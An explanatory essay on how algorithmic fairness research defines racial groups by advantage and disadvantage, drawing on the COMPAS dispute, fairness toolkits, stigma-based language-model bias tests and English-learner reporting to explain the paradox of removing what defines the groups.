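# Defining race by disadvantage in algorithmic fairness research, and the paradox of removing what defines the groups

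## What is compared when an algorithm is tested for racial fairness?

Research on algorithmic fairness mainly examines whether statistical models that help decide who gets a loan, a job or release on bail put some groups at an unjust disadvantage. The field developed mostly within computer science, with contributions from law, sociology and philosophy, and much of it concerns race in the United States. Comparing racial groups requires first deciding which groups there are and who belongs to each. Researchers have done this in several ways, often without comment. One common way is to describe racial groups as advantaged and disadvantaged groups. This creates a difficulty, because most fairness work aims to reduce the same disadvantage that is used to define the groups.

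### Two tests and a small table

*Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) describes the data setup that most of this work shares. Each row of a dataset represents one person. The personal data, X, are the facts on file, such as income and past debts. The group attribute, A, records the group to which somebody has assigned the person. Y is the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid. A model learns from past cases how X relates to Y, then predicts Y for new cases. The prediction is written Ŷ (read "Y-hat"). In the simplest version, A, Y and Ŷ each take only two values. A = 0 and A = 1 are the two groups, Y = 1 is the good outcome, and Ŷ = 1 is the favourable decision.

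The model need not use A, but deleting A from the data does not make a model fair, because other features can reveal the same information. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such features "redundant encodings". Researchers therefore need A to test a model's results, even when the model never uses it.

Demographic parity is the rule that each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate:

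Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The upright bar means "given that". Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as an improvement, applies the same comparison only to people who merit the favourable decision:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

In lending, these are the people who pay back their loans. An invented bank with 200 applicants shows how the two rules differ. The table includes whether refused applicants would have repaid, which no real bank knows.

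| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 48 | 32 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 12 | 8 |
| All approved (Ŷ = 1) | 60 | 40 |

The bank approves 60 per cent of group 0 and 40 per cent of group 1, so it fails demographic parity by 20 points. It satisfies equal opportunity because it approves 80 per cent of the applicants who would repay in each group, 48 of 60 in one and 32 of 40 in the other.

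Hardt and colleagues made two objections to demographic parity, and the table illustrates both. A bank with perfect foresight would approve exactly the people who would repay, 60 in one group and 40 in the other, and would still fail the test. The real bank could pass it by approving any 20 more people from group 1, even 20 who would all default. Equal opportunity has a different drawback, which is that it depends on Y and so does not correct for whatever history made one group less able to repay.

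Both rules remain in everyday use. A practitioner typically picks one such measure, computes it on test data and compares the result with a fixed threshold, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026). A common threshold is the "four-fifths rule", which requires the lower approval rate to be at least 80 per cent of the higher. The invented bank fails this test because its lower rate is only 67 per cent of the higher (40 to 60).

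All of these figures depend on how column A assigns people to groups. Suppose that a second clerk, going by photographs, moves ten people from group 1 to group 0, and that all ten are approved applicants who would repay. The bank's decisions are unchanged, but group 0 now contains 70 people who would repay, of whom the bank has approved 58, or 83 per cent. Group 1 contains 30, of whom it has approved 22, or 73 per cent. The bank met equal opportunity exactly before the change and now misses it by almost ten points, and the gap in overall approval rates has grown from 20 points to 30.

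### The labels in the COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute in the field was about figures of this kind. COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 7,214 people, treating every score above "low" as high risk. Among people who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, the opposite error was more common for white defendants, 48 per cent of whom had a low score, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants.

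If a low-risk score counts as the favourable decision, and people who do not reoffend merit it, ProPublica's finding is a failure of equal opportunity. By ProPublica's counts, 55 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend received a low-risk score, compared with 77 per cent of white defendants who did not reoffend. Demographic parity also fails, because 41 per cent of all Black defendants scored low, compared with 65 per cent of all white defendants.

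Northpointe answered that a high score meant much the same thing for everyone. ProPublica's own tables support this, showing that 63 per cent of high-scoring Black defendants and 59 per cent of high-scoring white defendants reoffended. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the now usual view that each side was right about a different quantity, and that the two quantities cannot both be equal across groups that reoffend at different rates.

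The reason is arithmetical. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, t the share of reoffenders with a high score, and f the share of non-reoffenders with a high score. Then the share of high scorers who reoffend is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). If t and f are the same in both groups and f is not zero, this fraction is larger for the group with the larger p. In the Broward data, p was about 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

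Both sides used the same race labels, column A, which neither had collected itself. ProPublica took them from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which listed defendants as black, white, Hispanic, Asian or Native American and marked 343 cases "Other". Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, asked Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, how the county had assigned the labels, but he did not know. Some police forces ask the person, some copy state records, and some go by what an official sees.

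National evidence suggests how race was probably entered in many such records. Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, interviewed people who manage these files and found that the entry usually starts with the arresting officer's report. Later agencies copy it and seldom correct it, because corrections are legally or bureaucratically difficult. The economists also linked court records to Census Bureau data, which are based mostly on what people or their families had reported. The two labels differed for 17 per cent of defendants. The errors mainly affected people identified in the census data as Hispanic, Asian, Pacific Islander or Native American, while officials usually recorded Black and white people as such.

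Clerical error alone probably does not explain a gap of more than twenty points between Black and white defendants, but it is a more serious worry for comparisons involving the other groups. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists the labels among several reasons why the COMPAS data make a poor benchmark for new methods. Another reason is that the outcome column records arrests rather than offences.

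The list of categories was also a choice. The county recorded "Hispanic" as a race, although federal standards then treated it as an ethnicity and called for a separate question about it. In 2024 the federal government revised those standards to call for a single question on race and ethnicity.

### What a racial label can stand for

Agreement between an officer's label and a census form shows that people sort one another in similar ways. It does not show what they are sorting by. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined papers from the field's leading conference and found that "race" in column A can stand for any of the following, among others:

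- a class that anti-discrimination law protects;
- a ranked status, with advantaged groups above disadvantaged ones;
- a numerical minority, which matters where a model has seen too few examples of a group;
- a "sensitive" attribute, a term from privacy research for information that people would rather not disclose, and one that fairness papers rarely define;
- a socially salient group, meaning one to which membership makes a difference in the setting under study;
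- an appearance, such as skin tone on a dermatologist's scale;
- an identity, or what people call themselves.

These meanings often pick out the same people, which may be why authors switch between them. But they can also pick out different people. Black South Africans under apartheid were a large majority of the population but held the lowest rank. A person may look white to an officer but call herself Hispanic on a form.

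The paradox arises from the ranked-status meaning, called here the status-based conception of race. On this conception, racial groups differ from one another by their position of advantage or disadvantage. The motivation for this view starts from the wider idea that race is a social construction. Hanna and colleagues explain that a socially constructed thing is real, but that historical events and political power created or shaped it and could have done so differently.

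Benthall and Haynes recount two cases in which American law defined whiteness differently. In 1922 the Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, on the ground that he was not Caucasian. The next year it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian man, on the ground that he was Caucasian but not white. Human bodies had not changed between the two rulings. The court was deciding who could have the privileges of being white, and it changed its definition accordingly. The census also changed its racial categories. It counted "quadroons" in 1890, but by 1930 it used a single category for everyone with any African ancestry.

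People who use racial categories every day tend to forget that society made them. Treating such a category as a natural fact about people is called reification, and it helps keep the category in place. A column headed "race", with one fixed value per person, encourages this mistake. Benthall and Haynes write, "There is nothing fair about racial categories," and see a dilemma for anyone who designs a model. A system that ignores race will reinforce the categories by passing on the inequality already in its data, while a system that uses racial labels reinforces them by using them, even for a fair purpose.

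That remark depends on Benthall and Haynes's view that racial classification in the United States is a system of unequal statuses, with white at the top and Black as the stigmatised category. Unlike eye colour, a status in this sense is a rank that other people confer, so a person alone on an island could not have a low one.

They take the idea of stigma from the sociologists Link and Phelan (2001), whose *Conceptualizing Stigma* defines it as labelling, stereotyping, separation, loss of status and discrimination occurring together where power allows them to take effect. People first pick out a human difference and label it. Link and Phelan prefer the word "label" to "attribute" because others affix a label, and because the word leaves open whether the label is accurate. Their examples include "Black" and "white", since the people under each label vary enormously and no clear line divides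 the two groups. People then associate the label with undesirable traits, and those who applied it come to see the labelled people as "them" rather than "us". The labelled people lose status and get worse jobs, housing and health care.

The loss of rank can then do harm by itself, even when no one consciously applies a stereotype. Link and Phelan cite experiments in which strangers worked together on a task for which race and sex were irrelevant. White people and men still tended to talk more, have their ideas accepted more readily and end up as leaders, though an observer would have found it hard to point to any single act of discrimination.

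Power separates stigma from ordinary dislike. Link and Phelan imagine psychiatric patients who call certain doctors "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, and avoid them. Every other component of stigma is present in some form, but the doctors do not become a stigmatised group because the patients lack the power to make their opinion matter in the doctors' lives.

If race is a status of this kind, the entry in column A records where other people have placed the applicant, rather than a trait of hers such as income. Researchers who hold this view have good reason to want to undo that placement. One way to do so is through fairness interventions, which are changes to data, to a model or to its decisions that are meant to reduce a difference between groups, such as a new approval rule at the invented bank. Abdu and colleagues point out that if disadvantage is what sets racial groups apart,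 a fairness intervention tries to remove what makes them distinct groups.

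## How common is it to define race by advantage and disadvantage?

Researchers on algorithmic fairness often describe racial groups as advantaged or disadvantaged, but it is harder to tell how many define race that way. The best evidence is a count by Abdu and colleagues, in the same study that pointed out the paradox. They found the language of status in 25 of 60 conference papers from 2018 to 2020, and the language of legal protection in 27. Nobody appears to have repeated the count on later papers, so the evidence for the years since comes from the wording of technical papers, from software and from tests of language models.

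### A count of 60 conference papers

The papers come from the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Amina Abdu, the study's first author, began with every paper from the three years. Abdu kept those whose abstracts contained a word such as "fair", "bias", "discrimination", "disparate" or "parity" and whose text mentioned race or racism. A manual check left 65 papers. Abdu excluded five of these because they were extended abstracts, with too little room to explain a choice of categories.

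Abdu then read the papers line by line and marked each passage that described what separates racial groups. Some headings for these passages, such as the idea of a legally protected class, came from earlier critiques, and others came from the papers' own wording. Abdu went through every paper again with the complete list of headings and grouped headings that were close in meaning.

| What separates racial groups | Papers (of 60) | Example of the wording |
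|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | 27 | "members of protected classes" |
| Status | 25 | "advantaged and disadvantaged groups" |
| Minority or majority | 17 | "racial and ethnic minorities" |
| Sensitivity | 17 | "sensitive attribute" |
| Social salience | 10 | "socially salient group" |
| A recorded label | 7 | "racial labels" |
| Appearance | 6 | "darker-skinned" |
| Identity | 4 | "self-reported race/ethnicity" |
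| Origin | 2 | "people of African descent" |

The counts add up to 115, almost two per paper, so many of the 25 papers under "status" also appear under another heading. An author might call race a protected attribute in the introduction and write about privileged groups in the methods section.

The other phrases that Abdu coded as status were "historically marginalized groups", "members of a dominant group", "privileged group" and "status categories". Calling races "status categories" is a claim about what a race is. But someone who thinks race is a matter of ancestry could still write "historically marginalized groups", meaning only that society has treated people of some ancestries badly. The count includes both uses, so 25 is probably too high as an estimate of how many papers define race by status. It is a better estimate of how many treat status as the difference that matters for fairness.

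Abdu and colleagues also recorded which values each paper stressed. Half of the papers stressed performance, which includes accuracy and efficiency, and 45 per cent stressed justice. Papers that stressed justice or avoiding harm or attention to context described race as a status more often than as a legal category. "Sensitive attribute" was rare in papers that stressed justice but common in those that stressed performance. The researchers most likely to describe race as a status are therefore probably also those most committed to removing the disadvantage.

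The study covers only the first three years of one conference and leaves out work in industry and government. Only one person coded the papers, so the study can't show how often a second reader would have agreed, and coding three papers differently could have put status ahead of legal protection. Abdu and colleagues do not claim that their results hold beyond the sample, and they note that the FAccT community has since become more critical of its own methods, including its use of racial categories.

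### Which groups did the papers compare?

A paper's description of race may not match its racial schema, the list of categories in its data. Of the 60 papers, 24 mentioned race only as an example or discussed it without using any categories. Another 12 left the groups abstract, for users of the method to specify. The remaining 24 named specific groups, using 14 different schemas in total.

Eleven of those 24 papers compared Black people with white people, or used close equivalents such as "African-American" and "Caucasian". Three compared white with non-white people, two compared Black with non-Black people, and two used skin tone. Eight papers had more than two racial groups, and between them these used nine different lists. Some papers used several schemas, so these figures add up to more than 24. No paper used the exact categories of the US census.

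A schema with two groups fits the status-based conception well, since it has one place for the advantaged and one for the disadvantaged. The fit is closest when the groups are white and non-white, because people classed as non-white are all outside the group at the top but share no ancestry, appearance or culture that white people lack. But two groups are also convenient for programmers, and a researcher who picks them may have no view about what race is.

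The papers seldom make it possible to tell whether they define race by advantage and disadvantage, because only 13 of the 60 gave any reason for their schema, including nine of the 24 with specific groups. Five papers appealed to relevance, for example to the history of race in the United States. Four cited earlier research, four pointed to the data they had, four gave technical reasons and three appealed to scientific standards such as reliability. Some gave more than one reason. Some of the reasons were weak. One paper combined race and ethnicity because the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office had recorded them in one field. Another had no data on race and used the first two-valued column in its dataset as a substitute.

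Only three of the 24 papers explained how they had classified people of more than one race. One gave them a "mixed" category, one put them under "other" and one left them out. Abdu and colleagues also mention the option of counting such people only in the historically marginalised group. A researcher who did that would be using status to decide who belongs to which race, as well as to describe the races.

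The decision can have consequences outside research. In a later summary of the study, Abdu cites Louisiana's recent effort to weaken the votes of Black residents by reclassifying multiracial Black residents as non-Black.

### Privileged is 1 and everyone else is 0

Someone has to tell a program which group is which, and people often do this by the groups' social status. Abdu and colleagues quote a 2019 paper in which Friedler and colleagues prepared data for several fairness methods. Some methods could handle only two groups, so Friedler and colleagues changed the privileged group's value to 1 and every other value to 0. Their example was "White" and "not White".

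Such a change can hide a large difference. Suppose that the invented bank from the previous section has a new set of 200 applicants:

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved | 60 | 33 | 17 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 66% | 34% |

If white applicants are coded as 1 and everyone else as 0, the second group has 100 applicants, of whom the bank has approved 50. Its approval rate of 50 per cent is 83 per cent of the white rate of 60 per cent, so the bank passes the four-fifths rule. But the rate for Black applicants alone is 34 per cent, only 57 per cent of the white rate, which clearly fails the rule. The high approval rate for Asian applicants offsets part of the gap. Abdu and colleagues warn that a choice of schema can conceal discrimination in this way when the groups it defines have similar outcomes.

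Two widely used toolkits differ in whether the user specifies which group is privileged. IBM's AI Fairness 360 has settings for a "privileged" and an "unprivileged" group, and measures demographic parity by subtracting the privileged group's approval rate from the unprivileged group's. With white applicants as privileged and all others as unprivileged, the result for the bank is minus 10 percentage points. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, takes "sensitive features" as input and has no setting for which group is privileged. It reports the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. With the three groups kept separate, that gap is 32 percentage points, between Asian and Black applicants.

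Users have some control over this. They could set only Black applicants as unprivileged in AI Fairness 360 and get minus 26 points, or give Fairlearn a column that already combines everyone who is not white. Even so, AI Fairness 360 requires the user to specify the privileged group in advance, and a negative result means that the unprivileged group did worse. Fairlearn orders the groups by their results, so the order may change from one dataset to the next.

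Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) observe that terms such as "sensitive features" and "protected classes" usually refer to the columns of a dataset for which someone computes a fairness measure, so this neutral wording does not amount to a rival theory of race. Benthall and Haynes (2019) had objected to something similar. In their view, Black and white are ranked statuses, but analysts treat them as names for unranked kinds of people. By that standard, the vocabulary of AI Fairness 360 is better in one respect, because it preserves the ranking.

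### What "privileged" means in later papers

This vocabulary is still in use. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) introduces group fairness by dividing the population into privileged and unprivileged groups. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) codes the privileged group as 1 and the unprivileged group as 0, and gives white and non-white people in credit scoring as an example.

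But authors define "privileged" differently. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which introduced IBM's toolkit, defines a privileged group as one that "has historically been at a systematic advantage". In *Reranking individuals* (2024), it is the group that does not usually suffer unfair treatment because of the attribute. In *Fair mapping* (2022), it is the group with the greatest advantage, such as the highest rate of positive decisions. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), it is the group that receives systematically better results from the model under test.

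These definitions can pick out different people. In the bank example, the privileged applicants are white under the historical definition but Asian under the definition based on the rate of positive decisions. The definitions also differ in whether a group can stop being privileged. Changing the bank's approval rule does not alter a group's history of advantage, but it can remove the group's advantage in current decisions. Under the definition based on decisions, a successful fairness intervention therefore leaves no privileged group.

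Some researchers let whoever wrote their software's default settings decide which races count as privileged. *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis* (2022), for example, tested nine fairness methods on four standard datasets, including COMPAS, and took its privileged and unprivileged groups from the defaults in AI Fairness 360.

*Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) uses "privilege" for a measured quantity. A person's privilege score is the difference between a model's prediction for them and the prediction they would get in a "fair world", where the protected attribute has no influence. The paper applies the method to mortgage and college admissions data. Race is already in the data before the scores are calculated, and two people of the same race can have different scores, so this use of "privilege" does not require the status-based conception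 of race.

### Race as one value of A

*Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) is the most direct recent criticism of this vocabulary. Wang says it is a "common refrain" for technical papers to introduce a protected attribute A, "e.g., race or gender", and then state that A = 1 is the privileged group. Two large surveys of the field support the point, because neither sorts fairness methods by the attribute they are for. Wang did not count how many papers contain the refrain.

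Wang objects that the formula treats racism, sexism and discrimination by age or disability as the same problem. One well-known benchmark applied each of 16 stereotypes, such as the belief that women should not work in science and engineering, to every group on its list. One resulting sentence was "Asians should not be in the STEM fields", which is nearly the opposite of the usual stereotype about Asian people.

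Racial groups also differ from other groups in ways that affect measurement. American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender. Counting a multiracial person in two racial groups can be informative, whereas counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful. A schema with only Black and white categories would have left out 11 per cent of Americans in 2023, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for a schema of men and women. Wang thinks that a general method, such as a measure of wage gaps, may work well for many kinds of group, but demands that researchers justify each time they transfer a method from one kind of group to another.

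If A can stand for race, gender or age without any change to the method, the only fact about race that the method uses is that one group has an advantage over another. Many technical papers thus work with a very thin version of the status-based conception, though the researchers may believe there is more to race than this.

Wang also notes, following the political theorist Wendy Brown, that oppression sometimes becomes the characteristic that defines and unites a social group. Wang's clearest example is disability. People with disabilities vary so much that no single trait unites them, and some scholars have suggested that what they share is marginalisation for being different.

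Reviews of the recent literature do not show how common the view is now. The largest, *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024), classified 1,570 papers from computer science and law. In 2023 about 10 per cent of papers focused on a particular demographic group, most often one defined by race or gender, up from between 2 and 6 per cent in 2017 to 2019. To count, a paper had to deal with the history or culture behind the discrimination; testing a method on data with a race column was not enough. But Lenders and Oloo worked from titles and abstracts, and recorded whether a paper was about race, not how it defined race.

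Researchers still seem to rarely justify the racial categories they use. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, writes that researchers discuss racial diversity more than before but give little attention to justifying their categories or to how people are placed in them.

### Tests built on lists of stigmatised groups

Research on language models also uses versions of the status-based conception. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) collected 1,508 sentence pairs from crowdworkers. One sentence in each pair is more stereotyped than the other, and the stereotypes concern historically disadvantaged groups, which the pairs contrast with advantaged ones. All three models they tested favoured the more stereotyped sentences in each of nine categories, including race.

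*Unmasking the Mask* (2021) sorts words under the headings "disadvantaged group" and "advantaged group". For race, the disadvantaged words include "african", "asian" and "jamal", and the advantaged words include "caucasian", "james" and "american". Since Americans can be of any race, "american" makes more sense here as a word for people of high standing than as the name of a racial group. The same list also uses it as the advantaged word for nationality.

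Later tests choose their groups by stigma. In 2018 the psychologist John Pachankis and colleagues published a list of 93 stigmas in the United States. The colleagues included Link and Phelan, whose definition of stigma the previous section described. The list covers illnesses, disabilities, occupations, religions and criminal records as well as racial groups. *Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Masked Language Models* (Mei, Fereidooni and Caliskan, 2023) uses the list to test models that fill in missing words.

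Nagireddy, Chiazor and colleagues (2023) turned the same list into SocialStigmaQA, a set of 10,360 questions about everyday decisions. In one question, a family doctor asks whether to refuse a new patient, and "yes" counts as the biased answer. Each of the 37 situations appears once with no description of the person, and then in three wordings for each of the 93 stigmas. One wording adds a reason to treat the person well, and another says that the speaker is unsure what to do. Two openly available models gave biased answers to between 45 and 59 per cent of the questions, depending on the settings and the wording.

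The list includes Black, Asian American and Latino people, among other racial groups, but apparently not white people. This follows from its purpose, since being white is not a stigma in the United States. As a result, the test compares a question about a Black patient with one about a patient who is not described, rather than one about a white patient. It can show that a model treats a person worse when she is described as Black, but not whether describing her as white would have made any difference.

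Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2025), in *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, gave the questions to three small open models from IBM, Meta and Mistral. They grouped the stigmas into five types that Pachankis and colleagues had derived from people's ratings of features such as how visible a stigma is and how dangerous it seems. The models gave biased answers to 60 per cent of questions about stigmas that people see as threatening, such as a criminal record, and to 11 per cent of questions about the type that includes old age and being Asian American.

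Gueorguieva and Caliskan suggest that the low figure may reflect developers' efforts to reduce bias against legally protected groups, which would leave other stigmatised groups less protected. The method may also miss some bias, because it counts any answer other than a plain yes or no as unbiased. Still, the gap is so large that a group's place on the list of stigmas is, by itself, a poor guide to how a model will treat its members. The list also could not define race without some further condition, since people with a criminal record are stigmatised too and nobody counts them as a race.

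*SDARE-Bench* (2026) continues this kind of work by testing whether models can detect and respond to stigma in conversations, both between two people and in groups. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* studies stigma in images generated by Stable Diffusion. The largest model in that study showed about 60 per cent of stigmatised identities with less varied skin tones than people without a stigma. Stable Diffusion also gave racial and ethnic groups more uniform skin tones than other groups.

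*Artificial Intolerance* (2026) studies stigma in the words other people use about a person. It tested nine leading language models on short medical cases, some written in neutral language and some with the kind of disparaging phrases that doctors sometimes put in patients' notes. All nine tended to recommend less intensive care when the notes contained these phrases. The study estimated the effect of the patient's demographic group separately, so a researcher using this design can remove the stigmatising words from a file without changing the patient's recorded group.

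## What exactly is the paradox, and when is it a real problem?

Abdu and colleagues write that some papers distinguish racial groups by power, privilege, vulnerability or stigma, and that fairness interventions then "attempt to mitigate the very disadvantage they use to distinguish between groups". They state this paradox in one sentence and do not return to it in their discussion. They do not call it a paradox, explain what harm it does or offer a solution. Benthall and Haynes had used the word "paradox" in 2019 for a related difficulty with using racial categories at all.

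The sentence can be read in at least three ways. It could describe a contradiction in the goal of making such groups equal, a problem with measuring progress towards that goal, or something quite harmless.

### Curing the sick and making them equal to the well

On the harmless interpretation, a successful intervention ends a condition. Doctors who treat malaria try to remove the illness that distinguishes malaria patients from everyone else. If they succeed completely, there are no malaria patients left, but that does not make the treatment self-defeating. Similarly, a society without racial disadvantage would have no races in the status-based sense, and a researcher who holds that conception could welcome the result.

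The contradiction comes from the way fairness tests state their goal. A doctor wants everyone to be well. It would be odd to state that goal as making the sick as healthy as the well, because anyone that healthy is not sick. Demographic parity states its goal in the same odd way if its groups are the advantaged and the disadvantaged. The rule compares two groups, so both must still exist when the bank passes the test. But if A = 1 means "disadvantaged", success would leave nobody in that group, and there would be no second rate to compare with the first.

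The measurement problem can appear much earlier, when an intervention has helped only some people. Those who gain enough leave the disadvantaged group, and those who gain little or nothing stay. A comparison of the two groups may then show a wider gap than before, even though nobody is worse off.

### An example with ten incomes

Suppose ten people have incomes of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and "disadvantaged" means having an income below 60. The five disadvantaged people average 30 and the other five average 80, so the gap is 50. A programme then raises the incomes of 40 and 50 to 70 and leaves the others unchanged.

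Whether the gap has narrowed depends on when someone sorts the ten people into groups. With fixed membership, each group consists of the same people before and after the programme. The disadvantaged group now has incomes of 10, 20, 30, 70 and 70, which average 40, and the gap has fallen to 40. With moving membership, each group consists of whoever meets the definition at the time of measurement. The two people at 70 have joined the other group, whose seven members now average about 77. The three people remaining in the disadvantaged group average 20, so the gap has risen to about 57.

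| | Disadvantaged group's average | Other group's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| After it, fixed membership | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| After it, moving membership | 20 | 77 | 57 |
| If everyone below 60 rose to 60, fixed membership | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| If everyone below 60 rose to 60, moving membership | no members | 70 | undefined |

Nobody is poorer after the programme, and the average income of all ten people has risen from 55 to 60. With moving membership, however, both groups' averages have fallen, because the two people who moved were the richest in the group they left and are poorer than the average of the group they joined.

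The result also depends on whom the programme helps. The programme gave 30 to one person and 20 to the other. If it had split that 50 equally between the two poorest people, they would have had 35 and 45, and nobody would have crossed the line. The gap would have been 40 with either kind of membership. An official whose performance is judged by the moving gap therefore has a reason to help people only if the help leaves them below 60.

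With moving membership, no programme can bring this gap to zero while both groups exist, because everyone in the disadvantaged group has less than 60 and everyone in the other group has at least 60. A test that demands equality between the two groups is therefore impossible to pass, which is the contradiction. If a programme raised all five disadvantaged people to 59, the gap would be 21 with either kind of membership. Raising each of them by one more unit would reduce the gap to 20 with fixed membership, but with moving membership it would leave the disadvantaged group empty, and there would be no gap to measure.

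If "disadvantaged" is instead defined relatively, as belonging to the poorer half, the group always has five members. After the original programme, the poorer half averages 38 and the richer half 82, a gap of 44. The gap can now reach zero, but only if everyone has the same income, and then nothing determines who belongs to which half. A social status is a rank, so this definition is probably closer to the status-based conception of race than a fixed income line is.

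### English learners in American schools

American schools have dealt for decades with a group whose membership changes. About one in ten public school pupils is an English learner, a pupil whom the school has assessed as not yet proficient in English. Federal law requires states to report English learners' test results as a separate subgroup and to use them in judging schools. Pupils leave the subgroup when they become proficient, and new pupils with little English enter it.

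In its regulations *Title I—Improving the Academic Achievement of the Disadvantaged* (2006), the U.S. Department of Education explained that the subgroup's results may not reflect the gains English learners have made, because successful pupils leave the subgroup. The department therefore allowed states to keep counting former learners in the subgroup for up to two years when deciding whether a school had made enough progress.

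The department also set limits on this. A state that counted any former learners had to count all of them, not just those with good scores. States had to leave former learners out of the subgroup in the other results they published, so that parents could see how current learners were doing. The department also refused to count former learners when it calculated funding for language teaching, because they were already proficient. Whether a former learner belonged to the group therefore depended on the purpose.

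The current statute, in the U.S. Code, extends the period to four years. *Trump administration* (Modan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the federal departments of education and justice announced that they would no longer rely on seven guidance documents on civil rights in schools, including protections for English learners. The four-year rule does not depend on guidance because it is in the statute.

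A time limit like this is a compromise between fixed and moving membership, and it can only postpone the problem. In the example with ten incomes, the two people at 70 would stay in the disadvantaged group for four years, with a gap of 40. In the fifth year the gap would jump to 57, even if no income had changed.

In 2013 the education researchers Saunders and Marcelletti published a study of this problem, "The gap that can't go away". PACE, a research centre for education policy in California, notes in its account of the study that some states put former learners in the same category as pupils who speak only English. The most successful learners then raise or lower the average of the group that schools compare the remaining learners with, just as the two people at 70 changed the average of the richer group. PACE calls on states to include the progress of former learners whenever they judge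 how well schools serve English learners.

A good argument against counting too many former learners is that it can mask how current learners are performing. Education Week (2016) reported this risk when Congress adopted the four-year rule, and the U.S. Department of Education had given the same reason in 2006 for rejecting a request to count all former learners, however long ago they had left the subgroup. Similarly, in the example of the ten incomes, the disadvantaged group averages 40 with fixed membership, and that figure alone doesn't reveal that three people still average 20.

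Following the same people over time shows whether those who started out disadvantaged have gained, while updating the group's membership shows how badly off the currently disadvantaged people are. Some education researchers therefore want separate results for current English learners, former English learners, everyone who has ever been one and everyone who never has.

Another solution is to group pupils by something that success at school does not change. In *Hidden Progress of Multilingual Students on NAEP*, Kieffer and Thompson (2018) used national test results from 2003 to 2015 to compare pupils who reported a main home language other than English with pupils who spoke only English at home. A pupil who becomes fluent in English can still speak Spanish at home, so fluency does not remove anyone from the group. Both groups' scores improved, but the multilingual pupils' scores improved two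 to three times as much in reading and mathematics.

In fourth grade, the gap between the two groups narrowed by 24 per cent in reading and 37 per cent in mathematics, according to *Hidden Progress of Multilingual Students on NAEP*, the American Educational Research Association's account of the study. In eighth grade, it narrowed by 27 and 39 per cent. Kieffer later found that such gaps on three international tests had narrowed by about 40 to 60 per cent since the early 2000s, as he explained for NYU Steinhardt, his university's school of education.

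These figures do not show how much current English learners improved, because the multilingual group also includes pupils who were fluent when they started school. The group's membership was not strictly fixed either, since the fourth-graders of 2003 and 2015 were different pupils. But the criterion for belonging to the group stayed the same, and getting better at English did not affect whether a pupil met it.

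Membership can also change when the pupils have not. In *Making English Learner Reclassification to Fluent English Proficient Attainable or Elusive*, Estrada and Wang found that two school districts had not reclassified a considerable number of pupils who had met every criterion for leaving the subgroup. Najarro (2026) reports in *How One State Is Fixing Bureaucratic Hurdles for English Learners* that California has now changed the criteria, and pupils there need to meet only one to leave this school year. If more pupils leave as a result, the average score of the remaining learners may change without anyone having learned more or less.

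According to the Migration Policy Institute's *Which English Learners Count When?*, states also differ in whom they count as English learners, and a single state may use one definition for test scores and another for graduation rates. The choice can affect many pupils. California has about 1.8 million current and former learners, a third of its pupils, according to *Accelerating English Learner Progress by Improving Reclassification* (Hill, Novicoff and Deng, 2026).

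### How far does the comparison with race go?

Schools intend pupils to stop being English learners. An article in the education magazine Kappan contrasts this temporary status with "static characteristics such as race or ethnicity". Schools also assess pupils' English before classifying them as English learners, whereas no official assesses a person's disadvantage before recording her race. If race is static, as the article assumes, people do not leave a racial group when their circumstances improve, and the measurement problem does not arise.

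Race has not always been so static. Abdu and colleagues describe how a largely Indigenous middle class gained economic and social power in Mexico after the revolution. The government responded by promoting a mixed, or mestizo, identity that it associated with modernity. People could escape Indigeneity by adopting modern technology and assimilating. If the people who prospered came to count as mestizo, a later comparison between Indigenous people and everyone else would not have counted their gains as Indigenous gains, just as test results for current English learners leave out pupils who have become proficient.

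In most fairness research, however, race is a label recorded in the data. When the invented bank approves more applicants from group 1, their entries in column A stay the same. A researcher who uses recorded labels and calls one group "disadvantaged" is describing the groups by their status but sorting people by their labels. If the bank reaches demographic parity, both groups will still exist, and the measured gap will fall to zero as it should.

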